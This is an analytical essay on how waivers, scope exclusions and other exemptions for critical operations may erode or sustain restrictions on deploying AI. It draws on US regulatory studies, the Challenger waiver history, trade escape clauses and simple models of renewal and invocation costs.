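# Exemptions for critical operations and whether they erode restrictions on AI deployment

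## What an exemption for critical operations is, and what would count as erosion

A deployment restriction is a rule that forbids some use of artificial intelligence, or allows it only after stated safeguards are in place. A government might, for example, bar its agencies from using a program to decide benefit claims until someone has tested it for errors. Such rules usually have exemptions, which lawfully exclude cases the rule would otherwise cover. Exemptions are commonly justified on the ground that an operation is critical because it meets a military need, responds to a threat to public safety, or provides a service that an agency cannot stop. Lawmakers used the same grounds in government purchasing, export controls and cybersecurity long before AI.

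People disagree about how these exemptions affect a rule over time. Some think they help keep a sensible rule in place when it does not fit an occasional case. Others think they spread until the rule covers only systems that hardly needed restricting. The answer may well differ by field, and the evidence in any field is hard to interpret without first defining an exemption and deciding what kind of growth would count as erosion.

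### Why rule-makers write exemptions

Every general rule gives the wrong result in some cases. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation adopted to serve a purpose. Legislators set the minimum driving age at sixteen because they want responsible drivers, knowing that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, which its purpose does not require. It is also under-inclusive because, read literally, it admits a bear. Exemptions are a remedy for over-inclusion.

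Drafters often leave an official the power to excuse cases later because they may not be able to list every exception in advance. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can state a legal rule's exceptions exhaustively, and Schauer likewise allows that a case nobody imagined may arise under a rule that fits perfectly today. In a 1969 dispute over a radio station's request to escape a broadcasting rule, a US appeals court described the waiver procedure as a "safety valve" for general rules, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission*. Another reason to allow waivers is that emergencies can make compliance impossible, according to *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

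This flexibility can weaken a rule. On Schauer's account, a rule exists only so far as officials follow it even where it gives the wrong answer. If they may set it aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose, it is a rule of thumb. He compares a police officer who must ticket everyone driving above fifty-five miles an hour with one who is told to "ensure safe driving" and must decide what that means. An exemption for "critical" operations gives an official something close to the second instruction, even when the rest of the rule is as exact as a speed limit. How much the rule still restricts then depends on how tightly "critical" is defined and who decides which operations qualify.

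### Kinds of exemption

Suppose a health service forbids hospitals from using AI to rank emergency patients until an outside laboratory has tested the software. This hypothetical rule can illustrate six lawful ways around such restrictions.

- A waiver is an exemption that an official grants for a particular system or transaction. The health service lets one rural hospital run an untested program for a year because it has no triage nurse at night.
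- A scope exclusion is written into the rule itself and removes a whole class of users or uses, without any decision in the single case. The rule does not apply to military hospitals.
- An emergency bypass is permission to act first and seek approval afterwards. After a train crash a hospital switches the program on, and it has seven days to send in an application.
- A pilot is a limited trial that may start before the safeguards are complete. Two wards use the program for six months while the laboratory works.
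- An extension moves a deadline. Hospitals that had to finish testing by January get another year.
- Reclassification is a decision that a system does not belong to the regulated category, so that nobody needs a waiver. The health service decides that a program which gives patients colour codes does not "rank" them.

Waivers, scope exclusions and reclassifications leave very different records. A waiver normally leaves a request and an answer. A scope exclusion produces no further decisions after the rule takes effect, and a reclassification may leave only a changed inventory entry, or no entry at all.

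There is no settled vocabulary for exemptions. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), the broadest empirical study of the subject in US law, divides them into "carveouts", which cover a category and are written into the rule, and "dispensations", which an agency grants case by case after the rule is made. Scope exclusions are carveouts and waivers are dispensations. An extension can be either, depending on whether it applies to everyone or to a single hospital. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) instead uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly given an agency the power to excuse someone, and "exemption" when that power is only implied. Two agencies' lists of "waivers" can therefore record different things.

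### The parts of an exemption

Every kind of exemption has six parts: a trigger, an approver, evidence, a duration, compensating safeguards and disclosure. Some drafters leave one or more of them unspecified.

The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the exemption. Some triggers are much broader than others. The US aviation regulator can waive certain flight rules for a drone operator if it finds that the flight can be conducted safely under the waiver's terms. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, can waive any of its regulations for "good cause".

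The approver may be a regulator with no stake in the request or the body that wants the exemption. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of the US border wall. A 2005 statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive legal requirements that would slow construction. The department waived more than two dozen laws, including those that require environmental reviews, for its own building projects. A district court held that it could not review the decision.

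Evidence is what the applicant has to show. In *Industrial Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1970), an appeals court put a heavy burden on applicants for waivers, who must bring arguments substantially different from those the agency weighed when it made the rule. A radio station in Pasadena, Texas, wanted relief from limits on its operation and argued that it was the city's only English-language station. The FCC answered that the Houston area, which includes Pasadena, already had twenty unlimited English-language services. By contrast, Coglianese and colleagues describe a missile sale to Saudi Arabia for which the State Department invoked an emergency provision in 2019. The provision let the sale proceed without the usual period in which Congress could block it, but in their judgement nobody ever showed that there was a real emergency.

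An exemption either ends on a set date unless someone renews it, or has no end date. ACUS asks agencies to announce the length of every exemption, "even if indefinite". A compensating safeguard is a substitute protection that the approver requires in return for the exemption, as when the drone operator proposes another method that is just as safe. ACUS would let applicants qualify by showing that their conduct achieves the rule's purpose in another way.

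Agencies differ in how openly they grant exemptions. The FCC posts waiver requests and decisions in a public online database. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted dozens of oil refineries, including one owned by the investor Carl Icahn, from renewable-fuel requirements, and the public and the refineries' competitors learned of it from a leak to the press.

### How common exemptions are in US federal law

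Arguments that exemptions swallow rules tend to rest on selected cases like these. Coglianese and colleagues instead tried to measure the whole body of federal law. They started with a method from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, which gauges the weight of regulation by counting terms that impose duties: *shall*, *must*, *may not*, *prohibited* and *required*. To these they added five words that lift duties, in all their grammatical forms: *waive*, *exclude*, *except*, *exempt* and *variance*. They chose these five from nineteen candidates because their meanings seemed clearest. They then searched for both sets of terms in the Federal Register (the gazette in which agencies publish their proposals, rules and notices), the Code of Federal Regulations (the binding rules in force), the statutes in the United States Code, and 1,210 regulations of the highest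 economic importance.

| Source | Words lifting duties | Words imposing duties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, 2016 | 146,894 | 746,742 | 1 to 5.1 |
| Code of Federal Regulations, 2017 | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 1 to 5.9 |
| Economically significant regulations, 1982–2016 | 10 in the median rule | 61 in the median rule | 1 to 6.0 |
| United States Code, 2019 | 80,566 | 524,647 | 1 to 6.5 |

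That is roughly one word lifting an obligation for every five or six imposing one. As a check, two coders with legal training read 150 of the words in context, and 95 percent carried the expected meaning. The ratio varies by subject, with tax regulations containing about one lifting word for every three imposing ones. A 2008 EPA regulation on small engines had one of the highest counts, with 761 lifting words, and its exemptions cover national security, testing and display models.

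It is less clear what the ratio measures. Coglianese and colleagues think it understates the reach of exemptions, and their reasons seem right. A single sentence saying that an administrator "may waive" a subpart can lift hundreds of duties, some exemptions use none of the five words, and most of the waivers that agencies grant do not appear in these texts. But the ratio may also overstate the reach of exemptions, because half of the lifting words in the Code of Federal Regulations are *except*, which drafters use for many purposes, including sending the reader to a different condition later in the same rule. The count shows that exemptions are an ordinary part of regulatory drafting, but it is a poor guide to how much they weaken the rules.

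The same data give little support to the claim that written exemptions are growing faster than rules. Between 2005 and 2017, the number of lifting words in the Code of Federal Regulations grew by about 20 percent and the number of imposing words by about 23 percent, so the ratio hardly changed. In the Federal Register, the share of lifting words has risen over a longer period, at times reaching one for every 3.5, but the Register also contains notices and long explanatory preambles, so it is weaker evidence about binding law. Neither series measures how often exemptions are used, and the same "may waive" clause can support one waiver a year or a thousand.

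The study's other main finding, which matters more for critical operations, is that waivers receive less oversight than duties. An agency that wants to impose a duty must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and publish the final text. If it adds a new duty late in the process, it may have to start another round of comments, but it can nearly always drop one without doing so. For waivers there is often hardly any set procedure. An agency also has its own reason to publish a duty, since it cannot enforce one it failed to publish, whereas a waiver works just as well unpublished.

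Courts add to the imbalance because a firm with a new duty can almost always challenge it, while the people the duty would have protected must show a particular injury, which is hard when the harm is spread thinly over the public. Courts also presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule in a single case. Coglianese and colleagues point to a 1980 case on benzene, a carcinogen, in which the Supreme Court rebuked the workplace-safety agency for claiming too much power to set limits. The agency had also left 800,000 service-station workers outside its stricter standard. The Court noted this exclusion but did not examine it further, though no party had objected to it.

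To see how much the public can learn about waivers, the same researchers sampled 150 provisions that let agencies excuse businesses, 75 from the statutes and 75 from the regulations. Only 15 percent of the statutory provisions and 20 percent of the regulatory ones came with any disclosure requirement. The researchers found nothing online for more than half of the provisions, and they found a list of who had received relief for at most a fifth.

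Weak oversight makes erosion possible but does not show that it has happened. Coglianese and colleagues say they make no claim about how often agencies exploit the gap, and they cite cases in which courts struck an exemption down. They also do not want exemptions abolished. In a shorter piece, *Unrules Can Unravel Business Regulations*, they write that rules "realistically cannot exist without unrules" and ask for more transparency and review. Epstein (2011), a critic of regulation, shares some of the worry. In *Government by Waiver*, he fears that firms which depend on officials for exemptions lose the ability to oppose those officials. That harm is real but separate from erosion, because an agency could grant only three exemptions in ten years, all to favored firms, and the rule would keep nearly all its force.

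### Exemption creep and coverage loss

People who say that exemptions erode a rule may mean either of two things. Exemption creep is a pattern of behavior by officials and users in which exemptions grow in number, length or breadth beyond what the original justification explains. Coverage loss is the share of the risk the rule was meant to control that now falls under exemptions.

Exemptions can weaken public protection without becoming broader or more numerous. In 1973 the EPA exempted ships' discharges from a water-pollution requirement because, as one of its officials later put it, the agency did not think the area important. For decades, ships entering the Great Lakes emptied ballast water under that one exemption and brought in zebra mussels, which clog drainage pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. Coglianese and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $17 billion a year,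 as of 1995, for the costs of contaminated ship discharges across US waters. Conversely, an agency might grant more waivers every year, on weaker grounds each time, for systems so trivial that the public loses almost no protection.

In US medical-device regulation, wide use of an exemption and trouble with the products that used it seem to have gone together. Devices "substantially equivalent" to one already approved can get a shortened review, and most new devices that undergo review now take that route. David Kessler, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called it "a little loophole" that became the rule. About 70 percent of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009 involved products that had used it. That figure is a rough gauge of how much known trouble came through the exemption. It does not show that the shortened review let through worse devices than full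 review would have, because one would expect the usual route to produce most of the recalls.

The number of exemptions can rise for innocent reasons, and anyone alleging creep has to rule these out. The simplest is that more applicants have problems the rule-makers did not consider, which is what the court required of the Pasadena radio station. A real emergency can also push the number up very fast. In 2020 the FDA issued a series of emergency authorisations for coronavirus tests and treatments, and a count from that year alone would make the normal rules appear to have collapsed. A better test of creep is whether the exemptions end when the emergency does, as they should.

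ACUS advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation, since the rule itself may be out of date. Coglianese and colleagues quote the lawyer Sean Croston, who compares this to parents letting a child stay up late on most nights. The child then has a new bedtime, and the parents should announce it. Each waiver may be reasonable, but together they can create a new rule without giving the public a chance to comment on it.

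A hospital that runs untested software without asking anyone is not complying with the rule, and the remedy is enforcement. Exemption creep calls instead for narrower conditions for granting exemptions or a stricter approver. ACUS distinguishes permission given in advance from a later decision not to pursue a breach. This distinction is less clear when an agency announces beforehand that it will temporarily not enforce a rule against anyone, as the Trump administration did for a range of environmental duties early in the pandemic. Such an announcement works like a scope exclusion, although the text of the rule stays the same.

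All of these distinctions depend on knowing why officials granted an exemption. If nobody recorded the reason, outsiders can't tell creep from justified use, which is a good argument for ACUS's recommendation that agencies publish written explanations.

### Measuring growth

Five measures cover most of what readers would want to know. The invocation rate is the number of exemptions that officials grant or users claim in a year, divided by the number of systems the rule covers. The refusal rate is the share of requests that officials turn down. The renewal rate is the share of expiring exemptions that get another term. Duration is the time from the first grant to the end of the last renewal, or to the end of the first term if there is no renewal. The share of risk covered is coverage loss as a percentage.

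The refusal rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. A rate near zero may mean that officials approve whatever reaches them, but it may equally mean that applicants with weak cases expect refusal and do not apply, or that staff talk them out of applying. A scope exclusion has no refusal or renewal rate because nobody has to apply for it or renew it, so only the share of risk is informative.

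Invocation and renewal together determine how many systems end up exempt. Take a fixed number of systems and exemptions that last one year. Let *x* be the share of systems that are exempt this year, *g* the share of non-exempt systems that gain an exemption each year, and *r* the share of exemptions that officials renew. Next year's exempt systems are the renewed ones, *rx*, plus the newcomers, *g*(1 − *x*). The share stops changing when

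*x* = *rx* + *g*(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *g* / (1 − *r* + *g*).

With *g* at 3 percent and *r* at 90 percent, the exempt share settles at 0.03/0.13, or about 23 percent. Lowering *r* to 50 percent reduces the share to 0.03/0.53, or about 6 percent. If officials renew every exemption, the formula gives 100 percent, so every system eventually becomes exempt, however rarely they grant new ones.

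Renewal has such a large effect because it determines how long an exemption lasts. A "one-year" exemption lasts ten years on average at a 90 percent renewal rate, and two years at a 50 percent rate. In the first example, halving the rate of new grants from 3 to 1.5 percent would reduce the exempt share from 23 percent to 13 percent, while cutting the renewal rate to 50 percent instead would reduce it to 6 percent. An agency that examines first requests closely but approves renewals with little scrutiny is probably putting its effort in the wrong place.

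Exemptions can also keep growing for years before they reach the settled level. Starting from no exemptions, the example with 90 percent renewals reaches 3 percent after one year, about 12 percent after five and about 17 percent after ten. Between the first year and the tenth, the stock of exemptions grows almost sixfold even though officials grant and renew them at the same rates throughout. This growth is creep if officials renew because renewing is easier than deciding, but not if the trigger still holds in each renewed case, since the original justification then explains it.

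The model is crude, because real rates vary and *g* should fall once the users with the strongest claims have their exemptions. It is most useful as a reminder that the total, whether rising or flat, does not prove whether standards have slipped.

### When a count of waivers misleads

The formula treats all systems as equally dangerous. Suppose five of a hundred systems are exempt, and each of the five carries ten times the risk of each non-exempt system. The exempt systems then carry 50 of 145 units of risk, so an exemption rate of 5 percent produces a coverage loss of 34 percent.

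Counting exemptions can also overstate erosion. In 2015 the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions in the United States, adopted waivers that excused about 94 percent of plans and sponsors from many reporting duties. It said it wanted to focus on the plans that posed the greatest risk to the insurance system. If it identified those plans correctly, the duties still covered most of the serious risk, even though nearly everyone was exempt from them.

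For critical operations, the count will probably be an underestimate, because whatever makes an operation critical often makes its failure serious. For example, investigators of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that officials had come to grant certain exemptions routinely to suit deepwater operations. Most were exemptions from tests of the blowout preventer, the equipment that is supposed to seal a well when control is lost. Officials had approved exemptions only days before the accident. When coverage loss is high, safety depends on the substitute safeguard. A strong substitute can reduce the danger, so high coverage loss does not by itself mean high expected harm.

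Counting waivers does not work at all when the regulator reclassifies systems. Suppose twenty of a hundred regulated systems hold waivers. The regulator then narrows its definition, and twenty-five systems leave the regulated category, including fifteen that had waivers. Only five waivers remain, so the regulator can truthfully report a fall of three-quarters, even though the number of systems operating outside the rule has risen from twenty to thirty. Something similar happened in US health insurance under the first Trump administration, which redefined "short-term" plans so that, without any waivers, more of them escaped the duties that apply to ordinary plans.

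A change of category can also impose duties. *Administrative Forbearance* (Deacon, 2016) recounts how the FCC reclassified broadband providers as common carriers in 2015, which automatically subjected them to a range of statutory duties, and at the same time announced that it would set many of those duties aside for them. A log of individual waivers would not have recorded either change. To detect such changes, an auditor needs a list of every system that was in the category before the change, including those that have since left it.

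## Why exemptions might spread, and why they might protect a rule

Counting exemptions, however carefully, does not explain why they grow. People who expect erosion have an explanation, which runs in five steps:

1. "Critical" is a vague word, and the applicant knows more than anyone else about whether it applies.
2. People blame an approver for a refusal that stops a mission, and seldom for a risk that has not yet caused harm.
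3. Each grant becomes a precedent, and each renewal is easier to get than the first grant.
4. Operators come to depend on the exempt system, so their claim to have no alternative becomes true.
5. Departures from the rule that cause no accident come to look safe.

Even an honest applicant and a conscientious approver could go through all five steps and end up with a rule that covers very little. But each step is open to a serious objection.

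### From a vague trigger to a dependent operator

Under Bretton Woods, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency if it was in "fundamental disequilibrium", but economists could not agree on what that meant. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, report that governments used the clause often and that effective cooperation suffered. Vagueness does more damage when the approver can't check the facts. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, model trade agreements in which each government knows how much political pressure it faces and the others do not. Similarly, if an agency says it cannot switch off its fraud-detection program for a month of testing, probably nobody else knows how long its staff could manage without it.

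A vaguely worded exemption can still be narrow in practice if an outsider interprets it. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments depart from their trade obligations for broad purposes such as protecting health. Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of those rules, counted 48 attempts to use these general exceptions in disputes, of which 46 failed. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) argues that the tests for using them constrain governments too much. Public Citizen's count excludes measures that no other government challenged. WTO disputes also involve an opposing government with a strong incentive to gather facts, whereas a domestic agency asking for a waiver usually has no opponent.

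The claim about blame sounds right for critical operations. A refusal is a recorded decision that can be traced to whoever signed it, while the harm from a grant is only a probability until something goes wrong. Yet some approvers lean toward refusal or delay. Epstein, in National Affairs, complains of endless delays at the FDA, where bringing a new drug to market cost about $1.5 billion by 2011. A common explanation is that approvers avoid whichever error is easier to see. Everyone can see the victims of a bad drug, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner.

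Granting a waiver can bring blame too. When the Obama administration invited states to apply for waivers from federal welfare requirements in 2012, Mitt Romney's presidential campaign ran commercials accusing Obama of illegally ending work requirements. The commercials had little political impact, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Whether officials are blamed for granting or refusing an AI exemption probably depends on which harm becomes public. A halted operation is obvious at once, but secrecy may hide for years the harm an exempt system does.

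An exemption sets a precedent because fairness requires treating like cases alike. Epstein points out that a government owes applicants this equal treatment because it has a monopoly over its own rules. If one applicant gets an exemption, a second who resembles the first has a good claim to one too, and a third then only has to resemble the second. Renewals are even easier to get because the system is already running and a refusal would mean turning it off. However, an approver who foresees this has a reason to refuse the first request or grant it very narrowly.

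Precedent alone does not always make exemptions more common. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, had an escape clause for industries that imports had seriously injured. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments invoked it 3.9 times a year between 1950 and 1984 and 3.2 times a year over the next decade.

Dependence is a stronger reason to think exemptions might spread. By March 2011 the US health department had granted 1,040 one-year waivers to organisations with very basic health plans, which covered more than two million people. Epstein asked what would happen when the waivers ran out. Whoever decided whether to renew them would know that two million people might lose their insurance. Those plans existed before the waivers, so the waivers did not create the dependence, but an exemption for a new system can. An office that gets a one-year exemption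 for an AI program may reassign the staff who did the work by hand and let their old database lapse. It can then truthfully say in the second year that it has no alternative.

On the other hand, an exemption can give operators time to build an alternative. Governments that use a trade escape clause sometimes have to draw up a plan for the protected industry to adjust, and US law limits the relief to five years, with a possible three-year extension. Records can show whether operators use such time well.

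### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The best-known study of how departures from a rule come to look safe concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and neither NASA nor the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected gas to touch them. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre objected to the design. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings, but the shuttle landed safely. As damage recurred on later flights, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered "acceptable", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

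NASA's ordinary procedure required a waiver for any component that was not fail-safe, as the Presidential Commission explains. The joint entered that category in December 1982, after managers accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup. In July 1985, after damage to a backup ring in another booster joint, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until someone resolved the problem. The booster project manager waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that senior officials reviewing Challenger's last flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

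In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people who repeatedly see evidence of a problem come to treat it as normal. She had set out to study misconduct but, according to a passage from her work in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, found that the most controversial decisions complied with NASA's own rules.

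*System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan, explains why the warnings failed to register. A flight with ring damage would be followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the fault. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Others happened so often that they seemed to show the machine was working as predicted. Meeting the schedule helped NASA secure its annual funding, and there was no time for a full hazard analysis of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA's four-tier flight review did not correct the error because the reviewers relied on information from the project teams whose judgement they were reviewing.

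The shuttle's first 24 flights, all without a disaster, were weak evidence that it was safe. If the true risk had been one in ten per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.9²⁴, or about 8 percent. If it had been one in twenty-five, the chance would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. That record was therefore decent evidence against a one-in-ten risk but poor evidence against a one-in-twenty-five risk, which is still very high. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day can build up a much more informative record, but only for failures that are frequent and that someone would notice.

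There are good reasons not to generalise too quickly from Challenger. Experience sometimes shows that a rule was too strict. Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, and says the drift occurred in how it handled ambiguous problems. The case is also famous because it ended in disaster, while waivers that did no harm get less attention. There must have been many of these, since every part that was not fail-safe needed a waiver.

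The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Foam debris had struck shuttles for years before it destroyed Columbia, and the investigators found the same organisational causes 17 years after Challenger, even though NASA had moved or retired the managers responsible for the earlier decisions. But Vaughan was on the investigation's staff, and the board used her earlier analysis, so the second case is not a fully independent test of her theory. The two accidents are strong evidence that the process can happen inside a formal waiver system, but much weaker evidence of how common it is.

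### How waiver power can keep a strict rule alive

The opposing argument is that a power to grant exemptions can help lawmakers pass a detailed rule. Lawmakers who fear that such a rule will go wrong, and who know how hard it will be to amend, may prefer a vague rule or none. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) argues that a power to waive gives them the confidence to write the detailed version. That version also serves as a baseline, because an agency that must replace a specified scheme with something as effective has more precise instructions than one that must merely do something effective. Waiver power can also help opponents agree on a law, because neither side has to accept its terms as permanent.

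Barron and Rakoff distinguish "little waiver", a limited power to handle exceptional cases, from "big waiver", a power to set aside a statute's main requirements. National security waivers can be either. The one in the Endangered Species Act is little, because Congress did not want the Act to override national defense but could not list every conflict in advance. Barron and Rakoff take their main examples of big waiver from education and health care, where Congress expected that agencies might substantially revise its rules. They also include the President's power to waive legal limits on the treatment of enemy detainees and the power to waive laws for the border wall. Their defense of big waiver therefore covers some exemptions for critical operations, but only where Congress chose to give that much power. If officials use a little waiver so freely that it sets aside a statute's main requirements,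 they turn it into a big waiver that Congress did not choose to grant.

Barron and Rakoff acknowledge that their proposal has dangers. Legislators can take credit for a strict rule that they know is unworkable, then attack the executive for waiving it. Or the executive may decline to issue a waiver because it would hurt it politically, so that a scheme nobody really wanted takes effect. Barron and Rakoff think these risks are worth running because the realistic alternatives are statutes that nobody can update and broad grants of power with no baseline. Their argument seems persuasive where a legislature is deadlocked, but it is weaker where lawmakers would have passed the same strict rule without the waiver clause.

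### Escape clauses and their cost

Trade agreements offer a more exact version of the argument. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments both do well if they keep trade barriers low, but each would do better in any one period by raising its own. The temptation to do so, *B*, varies with pressure from domestic firms, which neither government can predict. Without an escape clause, a government that raises barriers under severe pressure ends cooperation for good. With one, it can raise them for a period, openly accept a penalty, *k*, and return to the agreement with its reputation intact.

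The outcome then depends on *k*. At some cost *K*, a government would be equally well off using the clause temporarily or leaving forever. If *k* is no greater than *K*, a government keeps to the deal when *B* is below *k*, uses the clause when *B* is above it, and never leaves. But if *k* is very low, it uses the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. If *k* exceeds *K*, neither government uses the clause, and the first large enough shock ends the agreement. The two governments do best by agreeing on a moderate cost in advance.

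The history of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism gives some support to the warning about rigidity. Its members grew less tolerant of devaluations as monetary union approached, and Britain and Italy left in 1992. For a deployment restriction, the equivalent of leaving would be repeal, endless postponement or open non-compliance.

The trade figures also fit the prediction that people use exemptions more when the penalty for using them is smaller. A government that used the GATT escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Antidumping duties, which a government may impose on the ground that foreign goods are selling below fair value, required no compensation. Governments invoked the antidumping rules more than two thousand times after 1970, while use of the escape clause declined. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two routes also differ in what a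 government must prove. The economists Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa attribute the pattern to firms' better odds of winning antidumping cases. Rosendorff and Milner reply that firms' odds under the escape clause were poor because of the compensation or retaliation governments faced for using it.

Closing one route may also send users to another. *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016) discusses what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called the Law of Constant Protection, under which any trade barrier that governments remove "simply pops up elsewhere". Bhagwati himself thought this did not plausibly describe the late twentieth century, when trade became much freer overall. The possibility of such shifts is still a good reason not to judge a waiver clause by its own numbers alone.

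The comparison with AI rules has a serious weakness. Each government in the model tolerates the other's escapes because it may want one itself. A benefit claimant wrongly rejected by an untested program will never invoke the agency's exemption, and usually gets nothing when the agency does. *The Domestic Politics of Institutional Design*, which uses data on 330 preferential trade agreements, argues that even in trade, escape clauses help industries that compete with imports and hurt exporters. An exemption can help a rule survive politically while hurting the people the rule was supposed to protect.

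Economists have studied the same trade-off in a single decision-maker. *Commitment Vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person may later have a real need for the money, and no outsider can distinguish need from temptation. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is to require a minimum level of saving and leave the person free to choose above it. Halac and Yared apply similar reasoning to governments that are biased towards present spending. They note that fiscal rules cannot cover every contingency, so some discretion may be best.

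For exemptions, this suggests letting officials adjust a rule within limits while keeping minimum requirements that they can't waive, whatever emergency is claimed. The US education law known as No Child Left Behind had a similar limit. Good Authority's *Waiving at History* describes how the education secretary could waive many of the law's provisions but not its civil rights requirements. The drawback is that such requirements constrain officials most in the most urgent cases, including genuine emergencies.

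In their *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected part of the original result. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a loss that benefits nobody, and that this loss can fall on the person with the greatest need. It can be worthwhile because it discourages false claims.

### What different costs would do

Suppose a hundred operators want an exemption. Their benefits from it are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each exemption does 70 units of harm to other people. An exemption does more good than harm when its benefit exceeds 70, as it does in 30 of the hundred cases. Nobody else can observe an operator's benefit, so each operator decides for itself and invokes the exemption if the benefit exceeds *k*, the burden of invoking it.

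The number of exemptions is then 100 − *k*, and their average benefit is (100 + *k*)/2. Subtracting the harm of 70 from that average and multiplying by the number of exemptions gives the total net gain, (100 − *k*)(*k* − 40)/2.

| Cost of invoking, *k* | Exemptions | Exemptions that do more harm than good | Deserving cases without an exemption | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 250 |
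| 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 400 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 | −2,000 |

As expected, the best cost equals the harm. A cost of 60 also produces a higher total gain than a cost of 90. At 90, only 10 percent of cases are exempt, and all of them deserve to be. At 60, 40 percent are exempt, and a quarter of those do not deserve it. These undeserved exemptions are close calls that do little net damage, whereas a cost of 90 keeps out twenty operators with good reasons. An auditor who treats every undeserved exemption as a failure would choose 90, the worse of the two rules.

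These totals assume that *k* is a payment to the people harmed, so no value is lost. If *k* is pure waste, such as pointless paperwork, the conclusion reverses, and in this example it would be better to allow no exemptions. After subtracting *k*, operators keep (100 − *k*)/2 on average, which is never more than 50, while each exemption still does 70 units of harm. However, Ambrus and Egorov's result shows that waste can help in some settings.

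The erosion argument is that *k* does not stay where the drafters set it. Suppose an operator needs a benefit of at least 70 to gain a first exemption but only 40 to renew it, and suppose each operator's benefit changes at random every year. Then 30 percent of non-exempt operators gain an exemption each year and 60 percent of exempt ones renew. By the stock formula, the exempt share settles at 0.3/0.7, or about 43 percent, instead of the 30 percent it would reach if renewals also required 70. Three in ten of those exemptions do more harm than good, even though officials applied the right test to every new applicant.

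Dependence can also hide undeserved exemptions. Suppose again that the cost is 60 and each operator's underlying benefit is fixed, but that a year of relying on the exempt system adds ten units to the cost of giving it up. The forty exempt operators' benefits, which ranged from 60 to 100, would then range from 70 to 110. An auditor in the second year would find practically no undeserved exemptions, because the ten operators who should never have had one would by then need it.

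### Waivers as favors

Writing in National Affairs, Epstein worries about who gets waivers and what officials ask for in return. A city may excuse a developer from providing cheap apartments if the developer pays for a school or a train station. The FDA may relax one requirement in exchange for advertising limits that appear in no statute. Epstein wants courts to strike down conditions unrelated to the application, but he thinks the only real cure is a smaller government.

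In 2011 the education secretary offered states waivers from No Child Left Behind, but only if they adopted policies that had failed to advance in Congress. Black argues in *Federalizing Education by Waiver?* that states had no choice but to agree, because 80 percent of their schools faced sanctions. If Black is right, this was an abuse, but it was hardly erosion, since the states exchanged one set of duties for another.

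Epstein's evidence of favoritism is thinner. He lists Pepsico, Foot Locker and many union locals among the organisations that received health-plan waivers, and he asks how employers without political connections would fare. To answer that, we would need to know which applicants were turned down and whether their cases were any weaker, but he lists only recipients.

### What the records should show

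Both the erosion argument and the escape-clause theory predict heavy use of an exemption that organizations can invoke with almost no effort or penalty, so a large number of waivers doesn't show which is right. They differ on what happens over time when the effort, the penalty and the exemption's wording stay the same.

| Record | If exemptions erode the rule | If exemptions protect the rule |
|---|---|---|
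| Exemptions in force after an emergency | Stay high | Fall back |
| Renewals | Officials demand less evidence than for a first grant | Officials end exemptions whose trigger no longer holds |
| Limits in successive grants | Widen after quiet periods without new tests | Stay the same, or change after tests |
| Work on a compliant alternative | Stops once the operator has an exemption | Continues until the operator can comply |

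The protective theory also predicts that strict rules without a usable exemption will more often end in repeal, delay or open defiance. Making an exemption more burdensome should reduce its use, though an auditor would have to check whether users had switched to an easier route, such as reclassification. Epstein's theory predicts that, among applicants with equally good cases, the better connected will win more often, or that successful applicants will have accepted conditions unrelated to the risk.

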